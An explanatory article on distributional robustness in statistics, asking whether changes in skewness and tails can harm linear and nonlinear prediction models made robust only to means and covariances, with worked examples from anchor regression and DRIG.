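# Whether shifts in higher moments can harm a model made robust only to the mean and covariance

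## What moments are, and what it means to be robust to the first two

Distributional robustness is the study of prediction models that have to work on data unlike their training data. For example, a bank fits a model of loan defaults during a boom and still relies on it in the recession that follows. Statisticians call each set of conditions that generates data an environment, and a difference between the training and test distributions a distribution shift. In a typical case, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, train a model to predict the heart rates of intensive-care patients on data from hospitals in four regions of the United States, then test it on a Boston hospital that is not in the training data. Each region is an environment, and so is Boston. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, also count time periods and laboratory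 batches as environments. The analyst chooses what counts as an environment, so someone who wants a model to hold up across places would label the training data by place.

No model can withstand every shift, so each robust method protects against a specified kind. One family of methods protects against changes in the means and covariances of the data. This leaves out many shifts, since two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still look quite different.

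### Moments, and two distributions that share the first two

A moment is the average of a power of a variable, or of a product of several variables. The first moment is the mean, or ordinary average. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Covariance is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. Height and weight have positive covariance because tall people tend to weigh more.

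The covariance matrix of a list of variables $Z$ is a square table of their variances and covariances. The second-moment matrix $E[ZZ^\top]$, where $E$ denotes an average over the distribution, is calculated the same way but without first subtracting the means. It therefore equals the covariance matrix plus the outer product of the mean with itself. For example, the temperature of a room that stays at exactly 20 degrees has a variance of zero and a second moment of 400. The distinction matters because some robustness guarantees limit the second-moment matrix, and such a limit constrains the mean and the covariance together.

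Higher moments are averages of third or higher powers of one variable, or of products of three or more variables. If we subtract a variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation, the third moment of the result is called skewness and the fourth is called kurtosis. Skewness measures lopsidedness. Household incomes have positive skewness because a few very large incomes stretch the distribution to the right. Kurtosis measures the weight of the tails. Daily changes in share prices have high kurtosis because most are small but a few, such as those in a crash, are very large.

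Two distributions can illustrate most of the argument. The normal distribution is the bell curve. The Laplace distribution is two exponential curves back to back, with a sharp peak in the middle and fatter tails. When both have mean 0 and variance 1, they compare as follows.

| | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth moment | 3 | 6 |
| Sixth moment | 15 | 90 |
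| Share of values more than 1 from the mean | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| Share of values more than 3 from the mean | 0.27% | 1.44% |
| Share of values more than 4 from the mean | 0.006% | 0.35% |

For a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the moment of even order $n$ is the number of ways to sort $n$ objects into pairs, so the fourth moment is 3 and the sixth is 15. A Laplace variable with mean 0 and scale $b$ has variance $2b^2$ and even moments $E[X^{2k}] = (2k)!\,b^{2k}$. Setting its variance to 1 gives $b^2 = 1/2$, so its fourth moment is $24/4 = 6$ and its sixth is $720/8 = 90$. With mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth moment is also the kurtosis. (Many tables subtract 3 and list the "excess" kurtosis, which is 0 for the normal and 3 for the Laplace.) Both distributions are symmetric, so this pair tests only for problems in the tails, and a test for skewness needs a different pair.

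Suppose a technician monitors a sensor that takes one reading per second by plotting the mean and variance of its errors each day. Overnight the error distribution changes from normal to Laplace, with the same mean and variance. The plot of the mean looks the same as before. The plot of the variance stays at the same level but jitters a little more, because the sampling error of a variance depends on the fourth moment. Few people would raise an alarm over that. But errors larger than four standard deviations have gone from five or six a day to about 300.

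Whether this matters depends on what happens to the readings next. If the technician's colleagues only add them up, the mean square of the total doesn't change, as long as the errors are independent. If a later step in the calculation cubes each error, the mean square of the result is the sixth moment of the error, which has risen from 15 to 90.

### Loss, worst-case risk and the robustness set

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The most common is squared error, under which a forecast that misses a bus's arrival by ten minutes has four times the loss of one that misses by five. Expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the distribution of the data. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, like an electricity bill with a standing fee plus a price per unit.

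A structural causal model describes where the data come from. It has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its causes and a noise term for everything else. An intervention changes an equation or its noise. Take a household's heating $X$ and its gas bill $Y$, both measured as departures from the usual level:

$$X = \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = 2X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The equations, but not the household, come from a small example in Shen and colleagues. Both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5, since people turn up the heating and cook more when the house is full.

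Least squares, the ordinary way to fit a line, picks the slope with the lowest average squared error on the training data. That slope is 2.5, higher than the causal slope of 2, because heavy heating is also a sign that everyone is at home. Its expected loss is 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal slope. If a landlord then resets the thermostats without regard to who is home, his intervention adds an independent term $v$ to $X$. When $E[v^2] = 3$, the loss of the least-squares slope doubles to 1.5, while the loss of the causal slope stays at 1.

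The worst-case risk of a model is its largest expected loss over a stated set of test distributions, and that set is the robustness set. A traveller who leaves for the airport early enough for the worst traffic she thinks possible is minimising a worst-case risk. Her robustness set may include rain and roadworks and leave out a collapsed bridge. In symbols, a robust method looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_P[\ell(X, Y; \theta)],$$

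where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ for the robustness set. If the set holds every intervention by the landlord with $E[v^2]$ up to 3, the best slope is 2.125. Its worst-case risk is about 0.94, lower than that of either slope above.

The result depends largely on which distributions the analyst includes in the set. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the set contains only the training distribution, the solution is least squares, whose error can grow without limit after an intervention. If it contains every intervention on the inputs, however strong, the solution is the causal coefficients, which predict worse than necessary under the moderate shifts that are more common in practice. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) recounts how researchers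 have defined sets between these extremes by statistical distance from the training data, by limits on moments, or by causal assumptions. Shen and colleagues stress that using a plain distance makes the model too cautious, because including one plausible distribution far away in a single direction requires including implausible ones in all the others.

Two-moment robustness is a guarantee on test loss for every shift whose means and covariances stay within stated limits. Anchor regression offers a version for shifts in means, and DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients), the method of Shen and colleagues, extends it to variances and covariances. The landlord's set is of this kind. A landlord can turn every thermostat up by the same 1.7 units, scatter the changes according to a normal distribution with variance 3, or use a Laplace distribution with variance 3, which leaves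 a few tenants far too hot. The set includes all three shifts because each satisfies the limit on $E[v^2]$.

### A higher loss, or a better model elsewhere

Saying that a shift "harms" a model can mean that the model's expected loss goes up, or that it is no longer the best model to use. The loss can go up even when the model is still the best one. Suppose a teacher has to guess the height of an unseen pupil. Under squared error, her best guess is the class average. In a class with the same average but more varied heights, her expected loss is higher, but the average is still her best guess.

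The reverse can also happen. Let $X$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y$ be independent of $X$ with the same mean and variance. The best prediction of $Y$ is 0, with an expected squared error of 1. In the test environment, keep $X$ the same but let $Y = (X^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$. This $Y$ also has mean 0, variance 1, and zero covariance with $X$, so the means and covariances of the pair are unchanged. Predicting 0 still gives an expected squared error of 1, but a parabola fitted to the test data could now predict $Y$ perfectly.

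With a robustness set, the "best" model can mean the one with the lowest risk in a particular environment or the one with the lowest worst-case risk across the set. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) contains a simulation with two inputs, one that causes the outcome and one that the outcome causes. An ordinary fit uses both, and its mean squared error rises from 2.86 under the training conditions to between 8.93 and 13.86 under three different changes to how the outcome affects the second input. The model that ignores the second input has the lowest worst-case risk of any linear model across the three shifts. For each shift alone, some linear model that uses the second input does better, but an analyst would have to know which shift was coming to pick it. Finding a better model for the environment that occurs therefore does not refute a guarantee about worst-case risk,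 even if such a model exists for every environment.

### Whose moments stay fixed

"The first two moments stay the same" is an incomplete statement until someone says whose moments they are.

The moments might be those of the inputs alone. These are the easiest to check, because inputs usually arrive before outcomes do. In the intensive-care example, a new hospital knows its patients' admission data at once but has to wait 48 hours for the heart rates. However, robustness to shifts in these moments gives only weak protection. Suppose $Y = X$ in training and $Y = -X$ in the test environment, with $X$ of mean 0 and variance 1 in both. The loss of the model that predicts $Y$ by $X$ rises from 0 to 4, even though no moment of $X$ has changed, so higher moments are not the cause.

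Fixing the joint moments of inputs and outcome rules out this reversal, because the reversal would change the sign of the covariance of $X$ and $Y$. But to check the joint moments, an analyst needs outcomes from the test environment, which are often unavailable.

The third candidate is the noise that drives the system, the $\varepsilon$ terms of the structural causal model. DRIG's guarantee is of this type: it limits the second-moment matrix of the noise and leaves the rest of the noise distribution free. In a linear system, this also limits the second moments of the inputs and outcome, because they are weighted sums of the noise terms and their second moments depend only on those of the noise. In a nonlinear system, the second moments of the noise are not enough to determine them. If $X$ is pure noise and $Y = X^2$, changing the noise from standard normal to Laplace with the same mean and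 variance raises the variance of $Y$ from 2 to 5. Sola and colleagues note that guarantees against shifts of limited strength had been confined to linear settings. In their model, hidden features obey linear equations, and the measured inputs are a nonlinear function of those features. The limits then apply to the features and the outcome, and only indirectly to the measured inputs.

So the answer to whether higher moments can do harm depends on which of these an analyst holds fixed, and authors don't always say.

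### The question and the evidence

A distribution's skewness, tails and other features can change while its mean and covariance stay the same, or stay within the limits of a model's guarantee. The question is whether such a change can raise the model's expected loss, and whether it can make some other model the better choice.

For linear models under squared error, the question can be settled by proof. For other losses, there are bounds on how much damage a shift can do, and conditions on the distribution, some of them fairly mild, under which two moments are again enough. A separate line of work compares whole distributions instead of moments. The rest of the evidence is empirical. In simulations, researchers can keep the mean and covariance fixed while changing the rest of the distribution, for example from normal to Laplace. This is rarely possible with real data, because a new hospital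 or laboratory batch tends to differ in its means and covariances as well, so researchers have to separate any harm caused by the higher moments from harm caused by those differences.

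## The proof for linear models under squared error

Suppose a shift changes the skewness or tails of the data but not the means and covariances of the inputs and outcome. Such a shift cannot raise the expected squared error of a linear model or make another linear model the better choice. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG both depend on it.

### The quadratic identity

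Put the inputs and the outcome into one vector $Z = (X, Y)$. A linear model with slopes $b$ predicts $b^\top X$, so its error $Y - b^\top X$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $Z$, with weights $-b$ on the inputs and 1 on the outcome. The square of a weighted sum contains only squares and products of pairs. The weights are fixed numbers, so averaging gives

$$E[(Y - b^\top X)^2] = (-b, 1)\; E[ZZ^\top]\; (-b, 1)^\top.$$

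For given slopes, the right-hand side depends on the distribution only through its second-moment matrix. If two test distributions have the same second-moment matrix, every linear model has the same loss under both, so the same slopes are best under both.

With a single input, the formula becomes $E[Y^2] - 2b\,E[XY] + b^2E[X^2]$. For the household's heating and gas bill, these moments are 7, 2.5 and 1, so the loss is $7 - 5b + b^2$. As before, the loss is 0.75 at the least-squares slope of 2.5 and 1 at the causal slope of 2. Now suppose each noise term is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two terms match three times out of four. The variances are still 1 and the covariance is still 0.5, so the losses stay the same, even though the noise now looks nothing like a bell curve.

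The derivation doesn't assume normal data, independent noise or a causal model. It needs finite second moments, because the expected squared error can be infinite when a heavy-tailed distribution has infinite variance. It also compares linear models only with each other, so a curve can still become the better choice, as in the earlier parabola example.

The same algebra explains why ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the squared slopes, protects against noisy measurements, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues recount. If the test inputs contain independent measurement errors $\xi_k$ with mean 0, the expected loss rises by $\sum_k E[\xi_k^2]\,b_k^2$. If each $E[\xi_k^2]$ can be as large as $\gamma$, ridge regression with penalty $\gamma$ has the lowest worst-case risk. The penalty is the same for a thermometer that is always slightly off and one that is usually exact but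 occasionally far off, provided that their mean squared errors are equal.

### The intercept

Most fitted lines also have an intercept, a constant $a$ that the model adds to every prediction. To include it, treat the number 1 as one more input. The second-moment matrix of $(1, X, Y)$ contains the means of $X$ and $Y$ as well as their second moments, and the loss becomes

$$E[(Y - a - b^\top X)^2] = (\mu_Y - a - b^\top \mu_X)^2 + (-b, 1)\,\Sigma\,(-b, 1)^\top,$$

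where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $(X, Y)$. Fixing the means and covariances still fixes the loss.

If the model has a non-zero intercept, an analyst has to hold the mean fixed as well as the mean square. Suppose one landlord turns every thermostat up by one unit, and another turns half of them up by one unit and half down by one. The mean square of the change is 1 in both buildings, so a model without an intercept has the same loss in both. A model with a non-zero intercept generally has different losses, because the average change is 1 in the first building and 0 in the second.

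Shen and colleagues use a model without an intercept and limit only the second-moment matrix of the noise. Adding an intercept wouldn't improve their worst case, because some of the most harmful distributions in their robustness set have mean 0, and an intercept of $a$ adds $a^2$ to the loss under those distributions.

### From noise to loss in a linear causal model

In a linear structural causal model, the vector $Z$ satisfies $Z = BZ + \varepsilon$, where the matrix $B$ holds the causal effects and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Solving for $Z$ gives $Z = (I - B)^{-1}\varepsilon$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The model's error is therefore a weighted sum of the noise terms, $w^\top\varepsilon$, with weights $w = (I - B)^{-\top}(-b, 1)^\top$ that depend on the slopes and the causal effects. If the test environment has the same $B$ but different noise $\varepsilon^{\text{test}}$, the expected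 loss is

$$w^\top\, E[\varepsilon^{\text{test}}\varepsilon^{\text{test}\,\top}]\; w.$$

Only the second-moment matrix of the test noise matters. The noise terms can depend on each other, which allows for hidden common causes.

For the gas bill, the error is $(2 - b)\,\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$. At the causal slope $b = 2$, the heating noise drops out, so no change to the thermostats affects the loss. At any other slope, some of the heating noise remains, and its mean square adds to the loss.

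### Anchor regression

Anchor regression deals with environments that differ in their averages. The training data include an anchor $A$, a variable that affects the system without being affected by it. The anchor can be a label, such as a laboratory batch, or a number. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the inputs, the outcome and any hidden variables $H$ satisfy

$$(X, Y, H)^\top = B\,(X, Y, H)^\top + \varepsilon + MA,$$

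where the matrix $M$ determines which variables the anchor moves and by how much.

Write $r = Y - b^\top X$ for the model's error. When the anchor is a label, the error has two parts: its average in each environment, $E[r \mid A]$, and the deviation from that average. Anchor regression chooses the slopes that minimise

$$E\big[(r - E[r \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[(E[r \mid A])^2\big].$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises a model more heavily for predicting too high in some environments and too low in others. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the outcome only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden causes.

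The main theorem turns this penalty into a worst-case guarantee. At test time, a shift $v$, independent of $\varepsilon$, replaces the anchor's contribution $MA$. The theorem equates the objective above, for every $b$, with the largest expected squared error over all shifts that satisfy

$$E[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma\, M\,E[AA^\top]\,M^\top.$$

For matrices $P$ and $Q$, $P \preceq Q$ means that $w^\top P w \le w^\top Q w$ for every vector $w$. The limit therefore allows shifts only in directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and $\gamma$ sets how strong they can be. The shift can be a constant or a random variable with any distribution.

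Rothenhäusler and colleagues work through a small case. The anchor $A$ is a coin flip worth +1 or −1, $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, where $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent with variance 1. The slope is 1.67 for least squares, 1 for instrumental variables and 1.29 for anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$. In the test environment, a constant 1.8 replaces the coin flip in $X$. The expected losses are 4.66 for least squares, 5.00 for instrumental variables and 4.28 for anchor regression. Replacing the constant with a Laplace-distributed shift whose mean square is also $1.8^2$ leaves all three losses the same.

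The shape of the data does matter for another of their results, on how often the model does badly. If the data are normal, anchor regression minimises a chosen quantile of the expected loss across anchor values, meaning the level that the loss stays below for a stated share of those values. For $\gamma = 5$ that share is 97.5%, so the loss exceeds the level for 2.5% of anchor values. If a single anchor instead has a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the same model's loss exceeds that level for 4.2% of anchor values, although its average loss is the same.

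### DRIG

Environments can also differ in how spread out the data are. Suppose a landlord turns half the thermostats up and half down by the same amount. The average stays the same, so anchor regression has nothing to learn from this building. DRIG can use it, because DRIG compares the losses themselves. Let $L_e(b)$ be the expected squared error in environment $e$. DRIG minimises

$$\min_e L_e(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e \Big(L_e(b) - \min_{e'} L_{e'}(b)\Big),$$

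where the weights $\omega^e$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The first term is the loss in the easiest environment, and the second is the average amount by which the other environments exceed it.

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight on those differences. At $\gamma = 0$, DRIG is least squares on the easiest environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on all the data pooled. Values above 1 protect against shifts larger than those in training. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, DRIG approaches the causal coefficients, provided that the interventions act on every input but not directly on the outcome or the hidden causes.

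The guarantee assumes that one training environment, the reference, has no more noise than any other in any direction. Let $S^e = E[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$ be the second-moment matrix of the noise in environment $e$, with the reference as environment 0. The assumption is that $S^0 \preceq S^e$ for every $e$. It holds when environment 0 is an untouched control and the others add independent disturbances to it. It fails if an intervention makes some variable steadier, for example if a landlord locks every thermostat at one setting. An analyst can check the assumption, because it holds exactly when the observed second-moment matrices of $(X, Y)$ have the same ordering.

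Shen and colleagues also prove the guarantee under weaker conditions. They generated 10,000 random sets of three environments in which no environment qualified as a reference, and the weaker conditions held in 3,480 of the sets.

Their main theorem states that DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk of any linear model over all test noise that satisfies

$$E[\varepsilon^{\text{test}}\varepsilon^{\text{test}\,\top}] \preceq S^0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega^e (S^e - S^0).$$

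The proof follows from the identity. Let $Q$ be the matrix on the right. The loss in environment $e$ is $w^\top S^e w$, and the reference assumption gives environment 0 the lowest loss for every choice of slopes. Substituting these losses into DRIG's objective gives $w^\top Q w$. By the definition of $\preceq$, no noise in the set produces a loss above $w^\top Q w$, and noise whose second-moment matrix equals $Q$ produces that loss. DRIG's objective therefore equals the worst-case risk.

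Because the set does not restrict the shape of the noise, an adversary who could choose any shape, including noise terms that depend on each other nonlinearly, would do no more damage than one limited to normal noise.

DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective when the training environments differ only in their means and one of them is an unshifted reference. When the environments also differ in variance, DRIG can use more directions of shift. For example, with two inputs and a single intervened environment, a shift in the means reveals one direction, such as both inputs increasing together, while independent variation added to each input covers every direction in the plane.

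### A worked example

Shen and colleagues' first simulated example uses the earlier household as its reference environment. The second training environment adds to $X$ an independent normal intervention with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its mean square is 1.25. The test environment adds an independent intervention $v$ of a different strength. With equal weights and $\gamma = 5$, DRIG's guarantee covers every such $v$ with $E[v^2]$ up to $5 \times 1.25 / 2 = 3.125$.

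For a slope $b$, the identity gives a test loss of

$$(b - 2)^2\,(1 + E[v^2]) - (b - 2) + 1.$$

The table lists the result for six models. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss in the worst training environment.

| Model | Slope | Loss with no intervention | Loss at $E[v^2] = 3.125$ | Loss at $E[v^2] = 12.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
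| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the limit of DRIG's guarantee, its slope has the lowest loss of any slope. Its loss stays below that of the causal coefficient until $E[v^2]$ reaches 7.25, more than twice the limit. Beyond that, the causal coefficient has the lower loss, but this is because the second moment has grown.

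Changing the shape of $v$ does not change the loss if the mean and standard deviation stay the same. A normal and an exponential intervention, each with mean 1.25 and standard deviation 1.25, both have a mean square of 3.125. The exponential intervention never lowers a thermostat and occasionally raises one a lot, and its skewness is 2, compared with 0 for the normal. Under both interventions, the loss is 1.53 for least squares on the reference environment, 1.00 for the causal coefficient and 0.94 for DRIG.

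A more extreme landlord leaves 98% of the thermostats alone and turns the other 2% up by 12.5 units. The mean square is still 3.125 and the expected losses are unchanged, but a few tenants now account for much of the total. Under least squares on the reference environment, the expected loss is 0.75 for a household whose thermostat was left alone and 39.8 for one whose thermostat was turned up. Under DRIG these figures are 0.89 and 3.19. This concentration of loss doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the average, but it might matter to someone concerned with individual households.

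These calculations assume that $v$ is independent of the other noise, though zero covariance would be enough. If the landlord turned up the heating mainly in flats where people were at home, $v$ would have a positive covariance with $\varepsilon_Y$. This would change the losses, but it would also change the second-moment matrix, and the shift would fall outside DRIG's robustness set.

The second simulated example also intervenes on the outcome, so the error of the causal coefficient is no longer constant. With $\gamma = 5$ and test noise at the limit of the set, the causal coefficient has a loss of 1.15, compared with 1.31 for least squares on the reference environment and 0.96 for DRIG. Here too, a skewed or heavy-tailed intervention with the same second moments would give the same three losses.

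### Shifts in directions that the training data don't cover

A large $\gamma$ protects against strong shifts, but only in directions in which the training environments differed. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study what any method can achieve when the test shift goes in a new direction. In their setting,

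$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^\top X_e + \xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ changes between environments, while the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$, which can be correlated, keep the same distribution. The analyst has an upper bound on $E[AA^\top]$ for the test shift. The identity implies that the worst-case risk depends only on this bound, the causal coefficients $\beta$ and the covariance of the noise. However, the training data may not be enough to determine $\beta$.

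Suppose the gas-bill model has a second input, how often the household runs its washing machine, with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, each extra unit of washing goes with one extra unit on the bill. One explanation is that the machine takes hot water from the gas boiler. Another is that it heats its own water with electricity, and busy households wash more and also cook more with gas. If no training environment interfered with the washing, both explanations can produce the same training data, including the same higher moments, so collecting more of that data would not help tell them apart.

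Then a new laundry rota changes how much people wash by a random amount with mean square $s$. If the machine uses gas, a model with a slope of 1 on washing has the same loss as before, while the loss of a model that ignores washing rises by $s$. If the machine uses electricity, the first model's loss rises by $s$ and the second's stays the same.

If the analyst is sure only that the true effect lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss of the model with slope 1 rises by $4s$, because its slope could be off by 2. The worst-case loss of the model that ignores washing rises by only $s$. Ignoring washing is therefore safer for large $s$, even though washing was a useful predictor in training.

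Kostin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume a limit on the size of $\beta$ and define the worst-case robust risk as the largest worst-case risk over all mechanisms that fit the training data. For large shifts in new directions, the lowest achievable worst-case robust risk grows in proportion to the mean square of the shift, and the model that achieves it gives those directions no weight. Least squares and anchor regression usually give them weight when hidden causes link the inputs to the outcome, so their worst-case robust risk grows faster. A similar result holds for DRIG. When the test shifts stay within the directions seen in training, the analyst can calculate the worst-case risk even without knowing all of $\beta$, and anchor regression is optimal.

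Their simulations with normal data match the theory. When the test shifts were in directions seen in training, the risk of anchor regression levelled off as the shifts grew stronger, while the risk of least squares kept rising. When the shifts included new directions, the risk of every method rose linearly, but much faster for least squares and anchor regression than for the method that minimises the worst-case robust risk. All of this harm comes from second moments, not from skewness or tails. The guarantee fails because the analyst can't calculate the effect of those second moments from the training data.

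### Estimating from a sample

The results so far are about averages over a whole distribution, but an analyst only has a sample. Here the fourth moment matters, as it did for the technician's daily plot of the variance. If an error $r$ has mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and kurtosis $\kappa$, then $E[r^4] = \kappa\sigma^4$, so the variance of $r^2$ is $\kappa\sigma^4 - \sigma^4$. The average of $n$ independent squared errors therefore has variance

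$$\frac{(\kappa - 1)\,\sigma^4}{n}.$$

For $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 100$, the standard deviation of the measured loss is 0.14 if the errors are normal and 0.22 if they are Laplace. Measuring the loss as accurately with Laplace errors as with 100 points and normal errors takes 250 points. A change in the tails can therefore make a model look much better or worse on a small test set even though its expected loss hasn't changed.

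The tails can also affect which model the analyst gets. Suppose that in the second training environment of the worked example, the landlord turns 0.8% of the thermostats up by 12.5 units and leaves the rest alone. The mean square is still 1.25, so with unlimited data DRIG would again give a slope of 2.12. But in a sample of 100 households from that building, there is a 45% chance that none has an altered thermostat. DRIG would then be fitted to data that differ between the two buildings only by chance.

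The finite-sample guarantee that Shen and colleagues prove for DRIG therefore restricts the shape of the noise. It assumes normal noise, and they note that the analysis extends to sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails fall off at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover Laplace noise, although the theorem about worst-case risk does. For normal noise, the bound on the error in the slopes shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the size of the smallest environment's sample. The bound on the error in the estimated worst-case risk also has $\gamma$ as a factor, so the worst-case risk under stronger shifts takes more data to estimate well.

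Heavy tails can also strengthen the case for a robust method. Suppose a hospital has data on many of its own patients but outcomes for only a few. It could fit least squares to its own data or use DRIG-A+, a variant that adjusts DRIG's robustness set to that hospital. DRIG-A+ estimates most of its settings from the patients without outcomes and only one number from those with outcomes. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG-A+ has lower expected test loss than least squares when outcomes are scarce enough and the products $XY$ vary enough from patient to patient. The variance of $XY$ is a fourth-order moment, and heavier tails tend to raise it. This makes least squares less reliable on a small sample, so the hospital gains more from using other hospitals' training data.

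## What changes when the mechanism or the model is nonlinear

The quadratic identity applies to linear models when the joint second moments of the inputs and outcome stay fixed. If the outcome depends nonlinearly on the inputs, a change in the shape of the input distribution can alter those moments. If the model itself is nonlinear, its loss can change even when those moments don't. The two main examples below, one for each case, are invented. In both, the loss is still squared error, and the input distribution changes from normal to Laplace, with mean 0 and variance 1 throughout.

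### A linear model of a curved mechanism

Suppose the gas company adds a steep surcharge for heavy use and a matching rebate for light use, so that the bill depends on heating through

$$Y = X + 0.1X^3.$$

For normal $X$, the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is $E[X^2] + 0.1\,E[X^4] = 1.3$, so the best linear model predicts $1.3X$. Its error is $0.1X^3 - 0.3X$, and its expected loss is

$$0.01\,\big(E[X^6] - 6\,E[X^4] + 9\,E[X^2]\big).$$

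The loss is 0.06 for normal heating, whose fourth and sixth moments are 3 and 15, and 0.63 for Laplace heating, whose fourth and sixth moments are 6 and 90. The loss is about ten times as high with Laplace heating, although the mean and variance of the heating are the same.

The identity still holds and gives the loss as $E[Y^2] - 2.6\,E[XY] + 1.69\,E[X^2]$, but two of those three moments have changed. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ has risen from 1.3 to 1.6, and $E[Y^2]$ from 1.75 to 3.10. An analyst would need the new bills as well as the thermostat readings to notice these changes.

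Other shapes with mean 0 and variance 1 give different losses. For each shape, the last column lists the loss of the best linear model with an intercept.

| Shape of $X$ | Covariance of $X$ and $Y$ | Loss of $1.3X$ | Loss of the best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Normal | 1.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Laplace | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Exponential, moved to mean 0 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 1.80 |

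Both kinds of harm occur here. The loss of $1.3X$ rises, and another linear model becomes better. But refitting the line would recover little of the loss, because most of it comes from the model being linear. A cubic model would have no loss under any of the four shapes.

The harm has no upper limit. Suppose each household heats $a$ units above the usual level with probability $1/(2a^2)$, $a$ units below it with the same probability, and otherwise exactly as usual. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 for every $a$ of at least 1, and the loss of $1.3X$ is $0.01(a^2 - 3)^2$. When $a$ is 10, one household in a hundred is 10 units from the usual level, and the loss is 94. DRIG's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a curved mechanism, where a shift within its limit on second moments can still raise the loss by any amount.

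### A nonlinear model of a linear mechanism

Now let $Y = X$, and let the model copy its input but never predict below −3 or above 3. Whether $X$ is normal or Laplace, $X$ and $Y$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so this time even an analyst with all the outcomes would see no change in the joint means and covariances.

The expected loss still rises from 0.0004 to 0.014. The model errs only on values more than 3 from the mean, and its error is that distance minus 3. Under the normal distribution, 0.27% of values are that far from the mean, and the mean squared error on them is 0.15. Under the Laplace distribution, 1.44% are, and the mean squared error on them is 1. The linear model that predicts $X$ has zero loss in both cases.

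An overshoot is always smaller than the value itself, so the loss can't exceed $E[X^2] = 1$, but it can get arbitrarily close. With the same rare values of $\pm a$ as before, the loss is $(1 - 3/a)^2$, which is 0.49 for $a = 10$, 0.81 for $a = 30$ and 0.98 for $a = 300$. In the worst case, the clipped model is hardly better than a model that always predicts 0, which has a loss of 1.

Raising the cutoff doesn't improve this worst case, since a distribution's rare values can always lie further out. It does help against a particular distribution. For example, the loss under Laplace inputs is only 0.0008 with a cutoff of 5. Limiting the fourth moment also helps. The squared overshoot beyond 3 is at most $X^4/144$, so if the kurtosis is at most 6, as it is for the Laplace distribution, the loss is at most 0.042.

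### Which moments matter, and how much harm they can do

For polynomial models, one can list the moments that determine the loss. Expanding the square for a quadratic model $a + bX + cX^2$ gives

$$\begin{aligned} E[(Y - a - bX - cX^2)^2] ={}& E[Y^2] - 2a\,E[Y] - 2b\,E[XY] - 2c\,E[X^2Y] \\ &+ a^2 + 2ab\,E[X] + (b^2 + 2ac)\,E[X^2] + 2bc\,E[X^3] + c^2\,E[X^4]. \end{aligned}$$

The third and fourth moments of the input now matter, and so does $E[X^2Y]$. For a polynomial model of degree $d$, the moments of the input up to order $2d$ matter, as do the averages of $Y$ times each power of $X$ up to the $d$th. This follows from the same identity, with $X, X^2, \ldots, X^d$ treated as separate inputs. Methods that learn a representation do something similar with learned features instead of powers.

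When the mechanism is a polynomial too, the loss depends on moments up to an order of twice the higher of the two degrees. For the cubic gas tariff, that order is six, even though the model is linear. Suppose a sixth of the households are $\sqrt{3}$ units above the usual level, a sixth are $\sqrt{3}$ units below it, and the rest are at it. This distribution has the same first five moments as the standard normal, but its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15. The loss of $1.3X$ falls from 0.06 to zero, so a change in higher moments can also help a model.

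Most nonlinear models aren't polynomials, and no finite list of moments determines their loss. However, two moments still bound the loss if the model grows at most linearly, meaning that $|f(x)| \le A + B|x|$ for some constants $A$ and $B$. Since $(u + v)^2 \le 2u^2 + 2v^2$,

$$E[(Y - f(X))^2] \le 2\,E[Y^2] + 4A^2 + 4B^2\,E[X^2].$$

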